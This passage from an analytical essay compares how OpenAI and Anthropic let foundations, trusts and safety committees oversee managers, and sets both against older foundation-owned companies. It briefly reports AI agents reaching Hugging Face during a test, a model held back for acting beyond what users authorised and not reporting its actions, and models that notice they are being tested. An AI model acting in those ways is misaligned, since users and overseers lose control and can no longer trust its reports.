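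In the example, the directors would have to ignore the $50 billion profit and the $1 trillion that shareholders might lose. They could still consider what the public would gain from the model, so the rule does not force them to reject every risk. Not For Private Gain (2026), an assessment the same critics published almost a year after the restructuring, still calls the rule the most important concession that the two states won.

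Delaware News (2025) lists similar commitments that Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, obtained. The main safety conditions are:

- OpenAI Group must have the same mission as the Foundation.
- The Foundation must keep its Safety and Security Committee, and the committee's chair may not sit on the Group's board.
- Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors must have no seat on the Group's board.
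- The Foundation must have access to the Group's advanced research, models and employees.
- Members of a Foundation committee must be available to meet the attorneys general's staff twice a year, and the Group's senior executives at least every three months.

The Safety and Security Committee has the most direct power over managers. It oversees how all of OpenAI develops and releases models. Even if a model has passed OpenAI's own risk thresholds, the committee can require extra safety measures or halt its release. This matters because managers apply those thresholds, and a committee that could only enforce them would be unable to act if the thresholds were too lax.

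The committee's mandate has gaps, however. According to Not For Private Gain, the memorandum preserves the committee's earlier powers, but OpenAI has not published the September 2024 document that apparently describes them. The mission-only rule also does not explicitly cover other decisions in which profit and the mission might conflict, such as lobbying. Lobbying against industry-wide safety rules could increase the risk from every developer, and OpenAI's directors might be free to consider shareholders' profits when approving it.

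Halting a release would also come too late to prevent some accidents. The OpenAI agents that reached Hugging Face did so during a test, without having been released to customers for it. The committee oversees model development and can require safety measures, so it could probably intervene in training or testing. But the memorandum names only releases as something it can halt.

If the committee ignored a serious danger for commercial reasons, the attorneys general could in principle take the Foundation's directors to court, but they would first have to find out about it. The regular meetings should help, though most of the information would come from the directors and executives whose decisions are in question.

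### Anthropic's duty to balance

No comparable rule requires Anthropic's directors to ignore profit. They have only a public benefit corporation's usual duty to balance profit with other interests. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's public benefit as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of ...".

The duty does not say how much weight each interest should get. Suppose the directors multiply all harm to society by a weight *w* before comparing it with the $50 billion gain:

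*p* < *G* ÷ (*G* + *w* × *H*)

They would accept a risk of up to 0.5% with a weight of 10%, and up to 4.8% with a weight of 1%, the same as an owner who cared only about profit. Directors could call either choice a balance, and Delaware law generally protects such decisions if the directors are informed, have no personal interest in the decision, and do not reach a result that no sensible person would approve.

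The duty to consider the public is more useful as permission than as a requirement. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that Twitter's directors had little choice but to accept Elon Musk's high offer for the company, whatever they thought he would do with it. The directors of a public benefit corporation can refuse such an offer for the public's sake. Similarly, Anthropic's directors can hold back a profitable model without breaking their duty to shareholders, but their duty to the public does not clearly require them to.

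The trust has to work through these directors. According to the Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News, the trust elects three of the seven directors, and other shareholders, led by the founders, elect three. The trust nominates the seventh, but a board committee that the founders are expected to control must consent to that director's appointment or removal. Gadinis says that if the trustees disagreed with a release, they would have to try to remove directors and might be unable to remove a majority.

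It is also unclear whether a decision about a release would ever reach the board. Anthropic's staff test each model for abilities that could help cyberattackers, and the company then decides case by case whether to delay, restrict or withhold it. A board committee helps oversee safety, but Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for managers to defer to the board on such decisions.

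People outside Anthropic can do little to enforce any of this. Sharma reports that outside shareholders can sue to enforce the trust agreement only if they have held at least 10% of a certain group of voting shares for a year and keep that stake throughout the lawsuit. If the group consists mainly of ordinary Class A shares, 10% would cost roughly $85 billion at the offering's valuation. The trustees, the company and the founders' holding company can also enforce the agreement. No attorney general has a role at Anthropic like the one the attorneys general of California and Delaware have at OpenAI.

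In its prospectus, Anthropic warns investors, "We cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose" (quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*, 2026). A warning like this helps protect the company if disappointed shareholders sue, but it does nothing for people who have never bought its stock.

### What would trustees need to know?

Hershey's trustees can learn whether their school is well run by visiting it and checking its results. Novo Nordisk's foundation does not have to decide whether a new drug is safe, because regulators examine clinical trials before the company can sell it. In the United States, no agency has to approve an AI model before its release, so a developer's board may be the last group able to stop a dangerous one.

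The stricter threshold is also much harder to check. Suppose each safety test is independent, closely resembles real use and always reveals a failure if there is one. After *n* tests with no failures, the testers can be 95% confident that the risk is below *p* if (1 − *p*)^*n* is less than 0.05. They need about 60 clean tests to reach that confidence for a threshold of 4.8%, but about 6,000 for a threshold of 0.05%.

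Real tests fall well short of those assumptions. A thousand similar questions may all miss the same weakness, and nobody can stage a worldwide disaster as a test. Eastern Eye's *Anthropic devoted 80 pages of its IPO filing to warning investors* quotes Anthropic's admission that a model's awareness of being tested is "a significant limitation" on its ability to judge safety. Some dangerous abilities might also go unnoticed until after release.

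Trustees therefore have to judge how much the tests behind a reported risk of 0.05% or 4.8% could have missed. To do that, they need some technical knowledge, staff who do not depend on the managers for promotion, access to the models, and enough time to order more tests. Not For Private Gain says OpenAI's committee will have to be well resourced to be effective.

OpenAI has some of this expertise. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, is a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University. OpenAI also lists Paul Nakasone, a retired general who used to run the National Security Agency, as a Foundation director. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI, joined the Foundation's board in September 2026. He is only a non-voting observer on the Group's board, so he and Kolter meet the requirement for two separate directors.

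Anthropic says its trustees are meant to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good body for governing a company, but not for judging AI safety. Frazier calls the choice of five people for this job "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", and notes that the founders helped to choose the first trustees.

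The relevant experts are also likely to have worked for a developer or to know the people they must overrule. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that people immersed in Silicon Valley may sincerely believe they are helping humanity and fail to ask the right questions. Trustees from outside the industry would have more distance but depend more on the managers' explanations.

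### Have the trustees ever said no?

No published record shows OpenAI's committee overruling managers who wanted to release a model, or Anthropic's trust removing a director over safety. The clearest case of a nonprofit board using its power against an AI company's management is the OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023, which came before OpenAI's current rules and may not have been mainly about safety.

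In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to its leading model. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, says the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the limits of what users had authorised, or for telling them what it had done. OpenAI therefore gave up sales, at least for a while, to avoid a safety problem. But this was management's own account of a decision it supported, so it is weak evidence about what the committee would do if management objected.

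Robert Weissman, co-president of the campaign group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control of OpenAI "is illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. That overlooks the nonprofit's attempt to do so in 2023, but the attempt failed, so it does little to support OpenAI's case.

Fried also worries about the opposite problem. He told Fortune (2026) that the present directors are "not really constrained any more than the directors were constrained in 2023", but he does not expect them to do anything drastic soon because, by his account, Altman selected them. If he is right on both points, OpenAI's safeguards depend less on the committee's legal powers than on who its members are and how they were chosen.

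A veto can work without anyone using it, because managers may drop a risky plan if they expect the committee to object. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to know how well such companies are governed because they have to disclose little. Staff of the attorneys general can privately ask OpenAI's directors whether the committee has ever blocked a release, but nobody outside Anthropic has a similar right to question its trustees.

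## Which parts of foundation ownership can AI developers still use?

Anthropic told investors that its structure has no direct precedent among public companies, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*. Most of the parts come from older foundation-owned companies, though the combination is new. An AI developer can copy these parts, but most need additions to serve the same purpose.

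### Votes without equity

Separating votes from equity needs the least adaptation. The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's trust keep their right to appoint directors no matter how much new stock the companies sell, and investors are used to buying shares that carry little voting power. Lichtenberg cites data from finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. The share across all industries was 41%, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades.

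Ritter also found that technology companies with unequal votes beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, while those with a single class of shares trailed by 2.4 points. This doesn't prove that unequal votes raise returns, because the founders of the most promising companies can most easily insist on them. The extra votes usually go to founders, who own a lot of stock and want its price to rise. Investors have much less experience with a controlling body that might want to delay a profitable product.

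A company has to create the special votes early. Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a lawyer's newsletter, advises founders to write control into the charter before they sell the first public share. The founders of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, tried to add it seven years after the company went public, which led to a case in a Delaware court. Milton Hershey, by contrast, gave his company to the trust nine years before the company sold shares to the public.

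A foundation's votes must also give it control over the most important decisions. Hershey's trustees can change most things about the company through its directors, because the company owns most of its brands and factories. An AI developer's computing contracts and technology licences bind any new directors, so a foundation or trust would need to approve the largest of these deals before managers signed them.

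Neither developer is known to have such a rule. The OpenAI Foundation can veto major changes to the company's structure, which is a narrower power. Popular AI points out that Anthropic's prospectus explicitly gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. A ten-year, $110 billion contract is surely a matter of strategy, so the trustees can influence it only by advising the company or choosing directors.

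### Money from outside the company

The Scott Trust can support the Guardian through bad years because its endowment doesn't depend on the paper. Nearly all of the OpenAI Foundation's wealth is in OpenAI stock, so it does depend on the company.

If the Foundation sold a tenth of its stake at the November 2026 price, it would raise about $28 billion, assuming buyers would pay that price for such a large block. Withdrawing 3% of the proceeds a year, roughly the rate at which the Guardian drew on its endowment, would give the Foundation about $850 million annually. Its share of the company would fall from about 23% to 21%, and its right to appoint directors would not change.

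That income could pay for independent lawyers, safety researchers and tests many times over. It could not fund OpenAI through a long pause, because even the full $28 billion would cover only about eight months of operating losses at the third quarter's rate. Outside income can therefore make the overseers financially independent of the company, but OpenAI would still depend on its investors. Selling stock would also slightly reduce the Foundation's incentive to protect the share price.

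Anthropic has set aside 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, for its own Public Benefit Fund, according to Lichtenberg. They were worth around $75 billion at the offering's valuation. The fund's value would fall if Anthropic held back a model and the share price dropped, so it is not an endowment in the Guardian's sense. The fund is also separate from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose one share pays nothing. To hire their own experts, the trustees would need Anthropic's agreement to pay or another source of money.

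### Two boards or one?

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, seven of the OpenAI Foundation's eight directors also sat on OpenAI Group's board. Paul Christiano has since joined the Foundation's board, but he only observes the Group's board meetings. If nobody else has joined or left, seven of the Foundation's nine directors now sit on both boards, or six if the director who was due to step back from the Group's board has done so.

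This overlap has a reasonable defence. Directors who sit on both boards see the same documents and hear about trouble at the same time as the managers' other overseers. They also can't give managers conflicting instructions on behalf of the Foundation and the Group. At Ben & Jerry's, two separate authorities were in conflict for years, and the brand's own board ended up with the outcome it had opposed. At Novo Nordisk, the foundation's chair had attended the company's board meetings for months before he took over, which helped him act quickly.

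The objection is that nobody is left to check the company. Assuming ordinary majority rule, five of the Foundation's nine directors must agree before it can dismiss anyone from the Group's board. The two or three who sit only on the Foundation's board would need votes from at least two directors who sit on both boards and may well have approved the decision in dispute.

Christiano's position as an observer suggests how OpenAI could keep most of the benefit of having the same directors on both boards and remove much of the problem. An observer hears what the directors hear but has no vote to defend later. If five of the nine Foundation directors were only observers at the Group, a majority of the Foundation's board would be well informed about the Group and could still overrule it. This would also fit the Danish research, which found better results where the two boards were more separate,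 although those results concerned profits.

Anthropic's trustees are more clearly separate. Four of the five seats are filled. Lichtenberg lists the trustees as Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chairs the trust; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. They have plenty of experience running institutions, but by this description none has made a career of AI safety. Christiano, whose career has been in AI safety, was a trustee in 2023, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*.

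An outside supervisor would need the right to question the directors before a risky decision. The attorneys general have this right in some form at OpenAI, but no official has it at Anthropic. Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis told the Associated Press (via Boston 25 News) that much more information about Anthropic will come out when it goes public, but disclosure doesn't give anyone the power to act for the public.

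### How Anthropic chooses its seven directors

The trust's power comes from a single Class T share, which the trustees vote as a unit and cannot sell. The share has no expiry date and no claim to profits. Anthropic created this class in 2023. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, it explains that it wanted directors to balance profit and public benefit when decisions have consequences "far beyond Anthropic".

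In late 2023 the trust chose one of Anthropic's five directors, and Anthropic expected it to choose three of the five later. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), reports that by October 2026 the trust had four of seven board seats, one of them vacant. According to the Associated Press, the rules for the listed company give the trust less power.

| Date | Seats the trust fills alone | Seats stockholders fill | Shared seat |
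|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | 1 of 5 | 4 | None |
| Early October 2026 | 4 of 7, one of them vacant | 3 | None |
| After the listing | 3 of 7 | 3, with the founders holding 50.1% of the votes | 1; the trust nominates, and the board's nominating committee must consent |

Reuters had reported in September, from an early draft of the prospectus, that the trust would elect four directors. *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, the Reuters report in The Straits Times, does not mention a need for the committee's consent. Anthropic may have added that condition later, or Reuters may have left it out.

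The seventh director decides which side has a majority. Suppose the trustees want to stop a release and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refuses. The three directors whom the trust elects alone might vote to stop it, and the three whom the founders elect might vote to allow it. If the seventh also votes to allow it, the trustees cannot replace that director unless the founder-controlled nominating committee agrees.

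The founders can't simply fill the seat with an ally, because the trust nominates the director, but leaving it empty might suit them. According to loops, the chief executive broke tied votes under the rules in place before the listing. If Anthropic kept that rule, Amodei could settle a three-to-three split over his own plans.

The trust's own power helped the founders gain their place on the committee. Because the trust can elect most of Anthropic's directors, Anthropic qualifies as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules and is exempt from some of them, including the one that requires an independent nominating committee. According to a Reuters report on KSL, Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario's sister, on the committee that can block the trust's nominee.

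The trust has more influence over the board's safety and risk committee. The committee's two members are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. According to loops, the trust elected both. They can question managers about safety without the founders' consent.

TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* reports that Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told worried investors in November 2023 that what had happened at OpenAI could not happen at Anthropic. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic about the trust's design, told TheWrap that a similar crisis was possible there. The new rules make Israel's claim more plausible, because four directors would have to vote to dismiss Amodei and the trust fills only three seats on its own. But they also make it less likely that the trustees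 could force a change of course when one was needed.

### The founders' share, and what happens when they leave

According to Legal 500's comparison of seven drafts of the prospectus, the first draft had no special share for the founders, and a later one added it. This Class F share has no claim to profits but gives the founders their 50.1% of the general vote, including in elections for the three directors whom stockholders choose.

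The seven founders hold the share through a limited liability company, Founder LLC, in which each has one vote. While all seven are members, any four can direct the LLC. If only three remained, two people would control a majority of the general vote at one of the world's most valuable companies.

A founder loses that vote by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for cause. "Too many" seems to mean nearly all, because Lichtenberg calculates that a founder could give away 98% and keep a say. The founders would therefore keep control after donating the 80% of their stock they have pledged.

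Class F has no time limit, but it ends if the number of remaining founders stays below three for 90 days. According to Reuters, the September draft also counted founders' "successors" towards that minimum. If the final rules do too, and if founders can choose their successors, Class F could outlast all seven founders.

Once the share is gone, the board will divide into three groups of similar size with staggered three-year terms. Stockholders who disliked the mission could then replace only some of their directors each year. The directors elected by the trust would have more influence because no founders' majority would oppose them. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company from then on.

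Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that someone who doesn't share its mission obtains the Class T share. The directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions. This gives limited protection because the directors' duty is to balance the public's interests against profit, and the new holder would choose most of the directors.

### What it takes to overrule the trust

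*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) described the stockholders' power to override the trustees as a failsafe that protects investors. It said the majority required for an override would grow as Anthropic gained experience with the trust and the company's technology became more powerful, but gave no percentages.

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that Anthropic had not shown the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. In October 2026, loops searched Anthropic's certificate of incorporation for the power to overrule the trustees and found only a way to convert Class T into ordinary stock with the trust's consent. The power therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which was not public at the time.

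Longterm Wiki, a machine-compiled reference site that needs to be treated with caution, puts the threshold at 75% of the voting power until November 2025. The site's own check rates this as only partly right, because a 75% vote was one of two routes. The other depended on majorities of the founders' stock and of the preferred stock held by investors. The 75% also excluded the trust's Class T shares and some non-voting shares.

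It is unclear what percentage applies after the listing. Whether the founders' special share counts towards it matters just as much. Suppose the threshold were still 75%. The founders own about 10% of Anthropic's equity, all of it in Class A, the ordinary stock sold to the public. Class A makes up roughly 57% of the equity, so the founders have about 17% of the Class A votes.

| Votes that count | Founders start with | Support they need among other Class A votes |
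|---|---|---|
| Class F and Class A | about 59% | about 39% |
| Class A only | about 17% | about 70% |

If Class F counted, the founders could end the trust's power with the support of a minority of the other votes. If it didn't, they would need a broad coalition of outside investors. Both would become harder after the founders gave away 80% of their stock. They would then need about 48% of the other votes if Class F counted and 74% if it didn't, unless the new owners of that stock voted with them.

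Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing founders and employees, who have their own Class E votes, to overrule the trust together. This suggests that the rule may not be a simple percentage of all stock. If he is right, the failsafe has changed since 2023. Anthropic's early advisers presented it as a protection for investors, who might lose money if trustees acted rashly. It would now also let the people who run the company overrule the trustees who are supposed to oversee them.

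### Should anyone be able to remove the guardians?

Fried and Reiter think giving investors an override makes guardians easier to tolerate but also weaker. Ben & Jerry's shows what can happen without one. Fried told Fortune that the brand's directors could do whatever they wanted, however much it hurt Unilever, and "couldn't easily be removed". He called this "an ill-considered arrangement" and had assumed nobody would copy it. During the dispute over Ben & Jerry's, American states withdrew nearly $1 billion of pension money from Unilever.

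Eldar and Ørberg want to make guardians more independent of investors. A foundation that wants its company to serve a mission might have to give up profits, and it can't do its job if investors can dismiss it for giving them up. On this view, Anthropic's trust should fill the seventh seat alone, and the failsafe should be very hard to use.

The money raised so far doesn't settle the argument. Anthropic sold its stock with an override in place, which fits Fried and Reiter's view. But OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 even though its investors cannot dismiss the Foundation's directors. Their investment could equally mean that they were willing to accept permanent guardians or that they expected these particular guardians to give them little trouble.

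The time an override takes could matter as much as the votes it needs. If stockholders need two months to remove the trustees, the trustees can still delay a dangerous model for that long and explain their reasons publicly. They may not get that chance if the founders and employees can act in a day. A company could require a waiting period before any override and keep the trustees' safety decisions in force until it ended. Investors could still overrule the trustees, but only after hearing their evidence.

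Another group sees the founders as the real safeguard. Anthropic's prospectus describes its seven founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They left OpenAI together and have stayed united since. Anthropic points to products it has held back, including Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities that it restricted early on. It has also decided not to make image or video generators. That decision is weaker evidence of sacrifice, because the company used the computing power for its research and safety priorities, and some of that research may be worth more to it than the generators would have been.

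Founder control can also protect a bad decision. Reuters gives the example of Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg's votes let the company resist shareholders who raised concerns about children's safety for years. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve such concerns. These shareholders were asking for more caution, so insulating the company from them did not make it safer.

Unlike Meta, Anthropic spreads the founders' power among seven people. But all seven work at the company or have spent years building it, and each owns about $21 billion in stock. If all seven misjudged a danger, public investors could not outvote them, and the trust could not stop them without the seventh director. The trust is therefore weakest while the founders are in charge, and that period has no fixed end.

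### The features against the five pressures

The table sets six design features against the pressures on AI developers. The first four come from the older companies, and the last two are prominent in Anthropic's design.

| Feature | Need for capital | Employees' power | Strategic partners | Fast crises | Harm to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes separated from equity | Helps: new stock doesn't dilute control | Does nothing: staff can still resign | Helps: partners can own stock without votes, though their contracts still bind | Helps: the foundation can replace directors without winning over investors | Does nothing: votes alone don't make the holder count strangers' losses |
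| Separate foundation board | Does nothing: it brings in no money | Makes matters worse: staff may distrust directors they rarely meet | Helps: directors who didn't approve a contract can question it | Makes matters worse, unless its members attend company meetings as observers | Helps: directors can overrule the company without overruling themselves |
| Income from outside the company | Does nothing: developers' bills are far too large | Does nothing: it can't replace the value of employees' stock | Helps: the foundation can pay for its own advice on contracts | Helps: lawyers and experts can be ready in advance | Helps: overseers can afford independent tests and depend less on the share price |
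| Outside supervisor | Makes matters worse: reviews can delay a deal | Does nothing: officials can't order people to stay | Helps: officials can object to deals that narrow a foundation's rights | Does nothing: a crisis can end before officials act | Helps: officials can question directors who neglect the mission |
| Founders' majority of votes | Helps: the company can sell stock without risking a takeover | Makes matters worse: founders and staff can unite against the trustees | Helps: partners can't outvote the founders | Helps: four founders can settle a stockholder vote | Does nothing: the result depends on the founders' judgement |
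| Power to overrule the guardians | Helps: investors risk less if the guardians act rashly | Makes matters worse: staff may be able to defeat trustees without resigning | Does nothing: partners' Anthropic Class N shares carry no general vote | Makes matters worse: insiders could end a safety delay before anyone examines the evidence | Makes matters worse: stockholders can remove people who put the public first |
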